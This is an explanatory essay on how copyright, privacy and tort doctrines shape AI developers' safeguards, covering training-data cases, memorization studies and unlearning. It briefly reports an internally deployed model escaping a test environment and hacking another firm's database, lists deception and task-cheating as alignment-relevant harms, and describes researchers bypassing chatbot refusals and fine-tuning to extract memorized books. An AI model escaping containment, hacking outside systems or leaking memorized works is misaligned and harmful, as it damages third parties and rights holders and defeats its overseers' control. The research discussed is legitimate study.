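# How the legal doctrine used against AI companies shapes the safeguards they build

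## How a legal claim becomes a reason to build a safeguard

An AI developer in the United States can face lawsuits or government penalties under at least five bodies of law, or doctrines: copyright, privacy, product liability, consumer protection and negligence. Each doctrine determines what counts as a wrong, what the person suing must prove, what excuses the defendant and what a court can order. The five differ on all of these points, so they give developers reasons to build different safeguards, meaning changes to a model, a product or the developer's own procedures that are intended to reduce harm. For example, a company worried about lawsuits from novelists has different engineering work to do than one worried about lawsuits from the parents of teenage users.

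Most of these rules are much older than AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan calls advance regulation of AI development "anemic". Ramakrishnan thinks that until that changes, tort law (the largely judge-made law of civil wrongs) will govern most of the physical risk by default.

### From training data to a working product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, then filter out harmful material and delete duplicates. In the next stage, pre-training, a learning algorithm gives the model part of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine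 its output. The algorithm repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The resulting base model can do little except continue a text. It may have memorized some passages, meaning that its weights store them well enough for the model to reproduce them.

In post-training, developers make the base model useful. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Between rounds of this work they test the model. Some tests are hazard evaluations, which check whether a model can or will do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. At the system-integration stage, engineers add other software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and perhaps an output filter that checks each response before the user sees it. Developers then deploy the system, monitor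 it and update it.

The safeguards that keep working depend on how a developer releases a model. In a closed release, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then check ages, watch for misuse, cut off an account or point a distressed user to mental-health services. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall it, and a moderately skilled user can retrain it to remove its refusals. Filters and age checks that run on the developer's servers don't apply to downloaded copies. Changes to the training data mostly remain effective after download, because removing a model's refusals can't make it reproduce a passage it never stored.

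Developers also use their strongest models inside the company, mainly to speed up AI research. Outsiders know little about this internal deployment, but it can still hurt them. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked another company's online database. Ramakrishnan calls this the first known case of a misaligned, internally deployed model escaping a leading developer and doing damage outside it.

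Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to the public and runs coding agents on its own network. It can afford some of the following five safeguards this year, but perhaps not all.

| Safeguard | What it does | Stage at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for near-verbatim text | Blocks responses that closely match existing works | System integration |
| Removal of duplicated training data | Deletes repeated copies, so that the model memorizes less | Data curation |
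| Age checks with crisis routing | Restricts minors' use and directs users in crisis to human help | System integration and deployment |
| Hazard evaluations before release | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | Between post-training and release |
| Monitoring of internally deployed agents | Watches what agents do on the company's network and stops them if necessary | Internal deployment |

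In practice, developers combine safeguards at several stages so that protection does not depend on any single one, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. They are therefore usually deciding which safeguards to spend additional money on, rather than whether to have any.

### The parts of a claim

A federal civil case begins when the plaintiff, the person suing, files a complaint. As U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court to order something. Lawyers usually break the underlying claim into parts:

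- A duty or a right. The developer owed the plaintiff care, or the plaintiff held a right, such as an author's right to control copying.
- Breach. The developer fell short of the duty or infringed the right.
- Causation. The breach led to the harm.
- A recognised injury. The harm is of a kind for which the doctrine gives redress.
- Defences. The developer may have an excuse that defeats the claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. Fair use in copyright is the best-known example in AI litigation.
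- A remedy. The court can declare the parties' rights, issue an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) or award money.

The plaintiff has to show that every element of the claim is more likely than not true. If one is missing, the claim fails, however bad the harm was. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The customer would probably recover nothing from anyone under existing negligence law, which imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

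Before any evidence comes in, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, often arguing that the complaint describes nothing the law treats as a wrong. The Supreme Court set the modern test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which requires a complaint to contain "enough factual matter" to make the claim plausible (quoted in the Harvard Law Review's *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases*, 2009). The judge assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true, as FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary* explains in describing the 2009 decision. A claim that survives the motion is still unproven, but it moves on to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. For an AI company, those documents can include internal test results and staff messages.

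*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The parties agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the developer had been careless. Other plaintiffs sued without waiting for a verdict, filing seven suits against OpenAI in California courts on 6 November 2025 alone.

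A settlement creates no precedent and its terms often stay secret, whereas a ruling comes with public reasons that other judges can follow, and that lower courts must follow if an appeals court wrote them. According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a settlement or a judge's order. Developers therefore have to guess their exposure from a handful of early rulings. The size of a settlement still depends on the law, since neither side will accept much less than it expects from a trial. Ramakrishnan notes that each additional thing a plaintiff must prove lowers the amount she can settle for, and may stop her from suing at all.

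### The five doctrines in brief

Copyright lets authors control the copying of their works. AI cases concern both the copies developers make for training and the passages models reproduce for users.

Privacy law restricts how companies collect, keep and disclose personal information. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) find privacy risks at three points: when developers gather data to build a system, when users share private information with it, and when someone uses it for surveillance.

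Product liability makes sellers legally responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Some versions impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A 2024 European Union directive classifies software, including AI, as a product, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company there that fails to disclose evidence can face a presumption that its product was defective.

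Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Public bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general handle much of the enforcement, so a case can begin without an injured person filing suit.

Under negligence law, people and companies must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In Ramakrishnan's reading of current law, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

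### Expected liability

A company deciding whether to pay for a safeguard can estimate what it would otherwise expect to pay in court:

expected liability ≈ *p* × *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the system causes a given harm, *q* is the chance that a claim over that harm succeeds, and *D* is the damages or penalty. A claim succeeds only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the developer, sues, and establishes every part of the claim. A doctrine gives a developer reason to build a safeguard only if the safeguard lowers at least one of the three terms enough to cover its cost.

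The reasoning comes from the economics of accidents, which *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) summarises. If a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. A company that must always pay for the full harm, *h*, will choose the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. That sum is also the total expected cost to society, so the company's interest matches the public's. The two differ when some claims fail. If the chance of being held liable, *q*, is 40% and damages equal the harm, the company expects to pay only 40 cents for each dollar of harm it causes. Raising damages to *h*/*q*, in this case two and a half times the harm, would make its expected payment equal the full harm.

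Negligence works differently because the company's own care affects *q*. A company that meets the standard of reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so in the simplest model it spends just enough to meet that standard. It therefore has a strong reason to take precautions that a court will look for, but little reason to take others. Courts also sometimes misjudge how careful a company was, and Shavell notes that fear of such mistakes can lead companies to take excessive care.

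Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer's chatbot has a 10% chance of contributing to serious harm to a minor in a given year, that a claim would have a 40% chance of success (*q*), and that damages would be $50 million. Expected liability is 0.10 × 0.40 × $50 million, or $2 million. Age checks with crisis routing cost $600,000 and halve the chance of harm. Expected liability then falls to $1 million, a reduction larger than the cost of the safeguard. If a court also accepts the checks as evidence of reasonable care, lowering *q* to 20%, expected liability falls to $500,000.

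Now suppose there is the same 10% chance that an agent on the company's own network breaks into another firm's systems, and that the loss would again be $50 million. The two dangers differ only in *q*, the chance of a successful claim, which we assume is 2% here because the loss is purely financial and the victim may never learn where the attack came from. Expected liability is therefore $100,000. Monitoring that costs $600,000 and removes the danger completely would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but on liability grounds alone the company should not buy it.

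Hazard evaluations can move two terms in opposite directions. An evaluation that finds a problem lets engineers fix it, which lowers *p*, but it also leaves a written record. Courts admit internal safety reports as proof of what a company knew or could have foreseen, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), which also treats the quality of a developer's safeguards as evidence of whether it took reasonable care. If the chatbot company runs an evaluation but fixes only part of what it finds, the chance of harm might fall from 10% to 8% while the record raises the chance of a successful claim from 40% to 60%. Expected liability would then rise from $2 million to $2.4 million. If the company instead acted on all the findings and brought the two chances down to 4% and 30%, expected liability would fall to $600,000. A company that doubts it can fix everything therefore has some reason not to run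 the evaluation. Ramakrishnan expects tort liability to have this effect, though based more on theory than on measured behaviour.

The formula is rough. It leaves out bad publicity, insurance, the limit on what a company can pay, and the cost of litigation. Shavell cites estimates that these administrative costs, counting both sides and the courts, come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. An injunction does not fit neatly either, but a developer can count the cost of obeying one, for example by withdrawing a product, as part of *D*.

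### An argument in three premises

If expected liability steers spending in this way, the mix of doctrines that plaintiffs happen to use could shape AI safety for a long time. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. Firms build what liability rewards.
2. The doctrines now in use miss important alignment-relevant harms, meaning harms that arise because a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Deception, cheating on tasks and leaving a test environment are examples.
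3. Early doctrinal choices are hard to undo.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If firms respond mainly to customers, staff or regulators, the choice of doctrine matters little. If existing doctrines cover misaligned systems well enough, liability already gives developers the right incentives. If courts can easily change course, they can correct early mistakes once the harms become visible.

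Each of the premises is uncertain. Ramakrishnan's claim about firms' behaviour is only that the industry takes some risks seriously "perhaps partly because of its exposure to tort liability". One example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back a model with exceptional hacking abilities, but a company might well have done this without the threat of a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan is fairly optimistic about the reach of existing negligence law, which is general enough to cover internal deployment, stolen weights and open-weight releases, where product liability is harder to apply. But courts would have to widen the duty of care to cover the defrauded customer, and they have not yet done so.

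The strongest objection is to the third premise. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general doctrines such as tort and contract have adapted to new technologies case by case, and that the real danger of lock-in comes from early statutes written for a particular technology. Legislatures are already writing many such statutes. Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Even if Dickinson is right, early lawsuits may still cause lock-in through legislation, since Ramakrishnan observes that the new liability statutes mostly address harms already alleged in court, such as suicides after chatbot conversations. A legislature that takes its list of harms from the first lawsuits can lock in those lawsuits' priorities even where judges would have moved on.

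## Copyright: output filters, memorization and the source of training data

Rights holders have filed dozens of copyright suits over language models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) divides the disputes into three questions: whether a developer may train on a work without permission, whether the trained model is itself a copy of the work, and whether the model reproduces the work for users. Some suits raise only one question and others raise all three.

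A developer's best safeguard depends on where a court locates the infringement, and courts have already located it in the model's output, in its weights, and in acquiring the work or training on it. If the output infringes, filters and refusals help because they stop the copy from reaching anyone. If the weights infringe, a filter leaves the infringing copy in place, so the developer needs a model that memorizes less. If acquiring the work or training on it infringes, no later change to the model undoes the infringement, and only a licence or records showing that the data came from a lawful source will help.

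### Infringement and fair use

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, list three conditions for infringement under US law. The material must be protected expression rather than facts or ideas. The defendant must have copied it, which requires access to the original and substantial similarity to its protected parts. The copying must not fall under an exception. Protection is "thin" for a news article that mostly conveys facts, and covers only near-identical copying. It is "thick" for a novel, so even a reworded version can infringe if it takes the distinctive characters and plot. A filter that looks for matching strings of words therefore protects an AI company better against a newspaper's claim than against a novelist's.

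Plaintiffs who registered their works in time do not have to prove a financial loss. Federal law lets a court award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total grows with the number of works copied, so a developer with a large training set can face huge damages even if no user ever saw a copied sentence.

The main exception is fair use, a defence that the developer has to prove. Judges weigh four factors together:

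1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it is commercial and, above all, whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.
2. The nature of the work. Copying published, factual works is easier to justify than copying fiction.
3. The amount copied, compared with the whole work and with what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the work, especially if people could use the copy instead of buying the original.

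Output safeguards were part of fair use analysis before generative AI was. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan whole libraries for a search tool that showed only short snippets. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that the plaintiffs feared hackers would steal the scans. The judges found Google's security impressive and the fear hypothetical, but warned that poorly secured copies could outweigh even a transformative purpose. The US Copyright Office applied similar reasoning to AI in May 2025, writing that the third fair use factor weighs less heavily against a developer whose guardrails prevent infringing output. An output filter can therefore help a developer defend its training as well as its outputs.

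### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had also bought printed books and scanned them. Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased ones. Haviv and colleagues note that it mattered to the ruling on scanning that Anthropic neither increased the number of copies nor distributed them. Alsup held that keeping pirated books in a permanent central library was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them.

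The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Anthropic ran filtering software between the model and its users. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models retained compressed copies of the books, and still found the training to be fair use. He noted that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. On that reasoning, filtering outputs and buying books help a developer's defense, but reducing memorization that users never see adds almost nothing to it.

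Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. At trial, statutory damages for that many works could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not its models, and it did not release claims over outputs.

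In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but on narrower grounds. Thirteen authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than about 50 words from the plaintiffs' books, even with methods meant to draw out memorized text. This evidence was especially useful to Meta because Llama is open-weight, so the company could not rely on an output filter.

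Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about how much it matters whether training data was obtained lawfully. Meta had taken books from pirate libraries too, but Chhabria considered the downloads together with their eventual purpose, training, and did not treat them as a separate wrong. A claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other downloaders survived.

They also disagreed about the fourth factor. Chhabria thought AI-written books could flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones, and that this might often defeat fair use. But the plaintiffs had not supported this argument with evidence. Alsup rejected the argument. If later courts accept it, output filters will lose much of their legal value, since a competing novel can take sales from an author without repeating a sentence. Developers would need a licence or evidence that their products do not harm the market.

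Neither ruling binds other courts. The settlement ended *Bartz* before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning on training. *Kadrey* was not a class action, so its outcome binds only the authors who sued.

### ROSS

The first appeals court ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in a case against ROSS Intelligence. The start-up had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. It answered users' questions with passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright, so an output filter would have had nothing to block. But to train the system, ROSS had contractors write about 25,000 memos, with questions based on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in an opinion, written by Westlaw's editors.

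In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the Third Circuit, held that Thomson Reuters's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. The ruling upheld the trial court's judgment on 2,243 headnotes. ROSS never showed the headnotes to users, so it had no infringing output to block.

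*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court applied the four fair use factors. The court found the purpose of ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best", since both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. The amount copied did not favour ROSS, even though it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million free opinions, and the court said that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying. Market harm counted against ROSS because the company was building a substitute for Westlaw.

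This ruling gives developers a reason to keep records of where their training data came from, including data that contractors produce, but no reason to buy an output filter. ROSS did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying.

The ruling's reach is less clear. The court pointed out that ROSS's system was not generative AI, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. ROSS indicated in October that it would seek a new hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright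 Fight* (2026). The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large cases are.

### Munich and London on copies in the weights

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in London, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its training claim because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts at issue, a rare visible example of a filter ending part of a lawsuit. That left Getty arguing that the model itself was an infringing copy. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model does not store the images it was trained on. In December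 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. It held that song lyrics memorized in a model can be reproductions under copyright law. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. But the court held that this exception did not cover the lyrics, because a copy that remains in the trained model no longer serves any analysis, as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains. The judgment was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

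The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which still counts as a copy even though compression discards some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the court applied US law to the training and rejected fair use. Suno must stop reproducing six musical works for training, storing them as parameters in the model, and offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. This judgment was not final either when GEMA's law firm, RAUE (2026), announced it.

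The London and Munich decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the London court might well have found a basis for infringement if Getty had shown that the weights retained copies. In the Munich case, by contrast, Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* ties Suno's liability to outputs that reproduced the songs in response to relatively simple prompts. A legal disagreement remains, though. Pinsent Masons reports that some copyright experts deny that scattered information is a copy if the system assembles it only in response to a prompt.

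Under the Munich approach, blocking the lyrics in the chat window does not remove the copy the court found in the weights. Because copyright is territorial, that copy can also give courts jurisdiction wherever the developer offers the model. Training in a country with permissive law would then protect developers much less.

### How filters, deduplication and unlearning work

A near-verbatim filter compares a model's response with an index of protected works. To build the index, engineers strip out punctuation and capital letters, cut each work into short overlapping runs of words and store a numerical fingerprint of each run. The software does the same to each response as the model writes it. If enough neighbouring fingerprints match the same work, the software stops the response or has the model generate another. Allowing small gaps between matches catches copies with a few changed words.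 Requiring only a few matches blocks common phrases and legitimate quotations, but raising the threshold lets longer excerpts through. The filter can't catch a work that is missing from the index, and it usually misses a close paraphrase.

Google uses a filter of this kind. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response with a "recitation" code and the title of the matching book. They infer that Google keeps copies of those books for its filter. Google might keep only fingerprints of the books, but someone must have had the text to make them. This is a problem for a developer whose library is unlawful, because it may need the same books to build a good filter.

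To deduplicate training data, engineers first delete exact copies of documents. They then look for documents that share many short runs of words and keep one from each group. Some also delete long passages that recur in otherwise different documents. Deduplication works because repetition is a major cause of memorization. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that if a sequence occurs ten times in the training data, a model generates it about a thousand times as often as a sequence that occurs once.

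Deduplication is harder for famous books, because deleting every spare copy of a bestseller can still leave thousands of quotations from it by fans and reviewers across the web. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers, and how much of it the models they tested could reproduce.

Unlearning is for models that a developer has already trained. The surest method is to train a new model without the work, which for a large model is extremely expensive. Cheaper methods continue training the existing model with a modified goal, for example to minimise

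*L*(keep) − λ*L*(forget)

where *L* measures the model's prediction error, "forget" is the text to remove and "keep" is a sample of everything else. The minus sign pushes the model to predict the unwanted text badly. The number λ controls how hard it pushes. If λ is too small, the passage survives, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at other things.

Unlearning is also difficult to verify, since a model may stop reproducing a passage without losing it. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 3.1 405B after ordinary post-training, which, like unlearning, can suppress memorized text. By their measure of coverage, the base model reproduced up to 92% of a book, and the post-trained version between 10.5% and 24.5%. Further fine-tuning on novels by an unrelated author, Haruki Murakami, raised the figure to between 49.7% and 80.3%. A court that locates the infringement in the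 weights would have good reason to doubt a developer who can show only that the model now refuses to reproduce the text.

### How much text models reproduce

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorized. Older tests gave a yes-or-no answer for each passage, but chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a passage may appear in one response and not in the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore use probabilistic extraction, which measures the chance that a model produces an exact passage after being given the text that comes before it. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a passage of 50 tokens, the chance is the product of 50 conditional probabilities:

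*p* = Pr(token 1) × Pr(token 2 | token 1) × … × Pr(token 50 | tokens 1 to 49)

Each term is also conditional on the preceding text. The product, *p*, is usually tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% probability, *p* would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The study counts a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87% per token. A model rarely reaches that level on text it hasn't memorized.

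A small *p* still matters if people try often enough. The chance that the passage appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance per attempt, the passage has about a 63% chance of appearing within 100 attempts, and reaching 95% takes about 300. At the study's threshold of 0.1%, the chance after 100 attempts is less than 10%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that copyright law might need a higher threshold than science does, since the practical risk may be limited if reproducing a passage once takes thousands of attempts.

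They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They measured *p* for passages starting every ten characters in each book (about 27,000 passages in *The Great Gatsby*). Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given almost none of the text, it produced a near-perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book.

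This fits with Meta's victory in *Kadrey*, where the evidence concerned thirteen authors. Copyright infringement is judged work by work, so a low average rate of memorization across a training set doesn't protect a developer from a claim by the author of a heavily memorized book. This also makes class actions harder to bring, because the evidence may differ greatly between class members.

Commercial chatbots have more safeguards than downloaded weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested four chatbots available in 2025, measuring the share of a book that could be recovered in long, nearly exact blocks. The researchers recovered 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without first trying to defeat their safeguards. They had to get around the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Claude then produced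 as much as 95.8% of a book, while GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. Output safeguards therefore made a large difference in one product and very little in others. The Claude result also weakens a factual assumption in *Bartz*, that filtering kept infringing text from users, although an ordinary reader would not go to the same trouble.

Liu and colleagues examined whether fine-tuning removes these protections. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, a plausible task for a writing assistant, and tested them on 81 copyrighted books left out of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average, in passages of no more than 26 words. Afterwards, the share reached 85–90% for some books, and some passages exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Murakami alone led the models to reproduce books by more than 30 other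 authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, had about the same effect, while machine-written stories had far less. The researchers conclude that the models had memorized the books in their original training and that fine-tuning restored access to them.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) disputes the headline figure. Cooper, who co-wrote both the open-weight and the production studies, objects that the coverage score counts matches of only five words, while the field normally requires about 37. The plot summaries also gave the models names, events and phrases that they could assemble into short matches without having memorized the book. A better control would run the same procedure on books published after the model's training, which the model could not have memorized. Cooper estimates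 that the procedure cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, and it produced scattered fragments that a person would need the original book to put in order.

I find the criticism of the average persuasive, but it leaves the longest matches standing.

In tests across authors, Liu and colleagues report average coverage of 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. Long matches therefore made up roughly 3% of a typical book. By contrast, long matches in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. The study's controls compare the tested books with unrelated books and outputs, which measures chance overlap but not how much the summaries helped. Cooper accepts that passages of hundreds of words are genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more. The study is good evidence that refusals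 can hide memorized text, but it only weakly supports the claim that most books are recoverable.

### Whether clean outputs are enough

Haviv and colleagues argue that courts and researchers should judge what a model outputs and stop treating memorization as a proxy for infringement. In their view, extraction shows that a model holds information about a work, which is different from holding a copy. They compare the model to an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. The file contains all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can read it. Extraction also depends on what the user supplies, often including part of the work itself, so they argue that the user does much of the copying.

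The argument is strongest for passages that the model produces once in a thousand attempts, after the user has supplied the preceding text. It is much weaker for *Harry Potter*, where the model produced the whole book from almost no input. In that case the weights work more like an MP3 file than a locked PDF. The dispute turns on how easily a work must be retrievable before the stored version legally counts as a copy. The Munich court's emphasis on simple prompts suggests one possible test, which is whether such prompts can retrieve the work.

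Utsunomiya and colleagues (2026) take the stricter position that if the developer had no right to make the training copies, a later filter or unlearning can prevent further infringement but can't make those copies lawful. *ROSS* and Alsup's treatment of the pirated library both fit this position well. Haviv and colleagues instead start from the premise that training on copyrighted works is probably fair use. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the training was lawful. If it was, output tests can resolve most of the remaining copyright questions.

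The two rules would also lead developers to spend money at different times. Judging only outputs gives a company little reason to care where its data came from, provided its filter works. The stricter rule gives a company a strong reason to check its sources before training, but once it has trained on pirated books, a filter does not reduce its liability for that copying. The company would still want a filter to avoid new claims over outputs. Applying each rule to its own act of copying would preserve both incentives.

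### Copyright and the five safeguards

Of the five safeguards that the developer in the previous section was considering, copyright gives it a reason to buy two.

| Safeguard | Infringement in outputs | Infringement in weights | Infringement in acquisition or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for near-verbatim text | Strong reason to buy | Little value, since the copy remains | Can support fair use, as in *Bartz*, but could not have helped ROSS |
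| Removal of duplicated training data | Useful, especially for open-weight models | Strong reason to buy | Little or no value |
| Age checks with crisis routing | None | None | None |
| Hazard evaluations before release | None, unless they include extraction tests | None, unless they include extraction tests | None |
| Monitoring of internally deployed agents | None | None | None |

Acquiring training data lawfully isn't in the table, but it may affect liability more than any measure that is. Suppose a developer wants to train on 100,000 books. At the rate in the Anthropic settlement, pirating them could cost $300 million. Buying them at $20 each would cost $2 million, plus scanning, and under Alsup's reasoning the developer could then train on them. Under the reasoning in *ROSS*, buying copies might not be enough if the product competes with the books, and the developer would need licences.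 Neither buying nor licensing the books would help stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment.

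## Privacy law: extraction tests, deletion and limits on keeping data

Privacy law gives people some control over information about them, including who collects it, for what purpose, how long they keep it and who they share it with. Like copyright, it gives developers a reason to care about what a model has memorized, but it can cover personal facts such as phone numbers, which copyright doesn't protect. A model could recite a whole Shakespeare play without breaking either law, but outputting a private person's ten-digit phone number may break privacy law. Many extraction tests look for matching passages of about 50 tokens, so they can miss a phone number.

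Privacy law can also apply to false statements. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person has produced information about that person, even though it copied nothing.

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and state laws usually exempt information that is already public. California amended its privacy statute in 2024 to say that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. But the statute's right to deletion covers only what a business collected from the person asking, so it does little for someone whose details a developer scraped from another site. European and Canadian laws have no exemption for public information that broad. American developers sell in both places, and regulators there have written much of the detailed guidance.

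### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. A developer whose model counts as anonymous can therefore run it without most of the law's obligations. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, when a model counts as anonymous.

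Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its weights. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone extracts a person's data directly from it and the likelihood that someone obtains the data by querying it, on purpose or by accident, must both be insignificant for every person whose data went into training. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

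The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". The test applies to each person, so a model that reliably gives out one person's address fails it even if its average rate of memorization is low.

To support a claim that its model is anonymous, a developer can show how it chose its sources, removed personal data before training and used privacy-preserving training methods. It can also show the results of simulated attacks designed to make the model repeat training text, to work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) or to reconstruct training data from the model's behaviour (model inversion). The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

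Output filters protect developers less under privacy law than under copyright law. The EDPB accepts that filters can make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but notes that they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. Anyone could have that access to an open-weight model.

The opinion also gives developers a reason to keep records. If a developer's documents don't let a regulator confirm that its measures worked, the regulator may conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. A company can therefore get into trouble under the GDPR for having no test results, even though such results can be used against it in a negligence case.

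The EDPB considers that if a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but then makes the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use. Regulators can still penalise the training itself. The EDPB's position gives developers a stronger reason to remove memorized data after training than *Bartz* or *ROSS* did.

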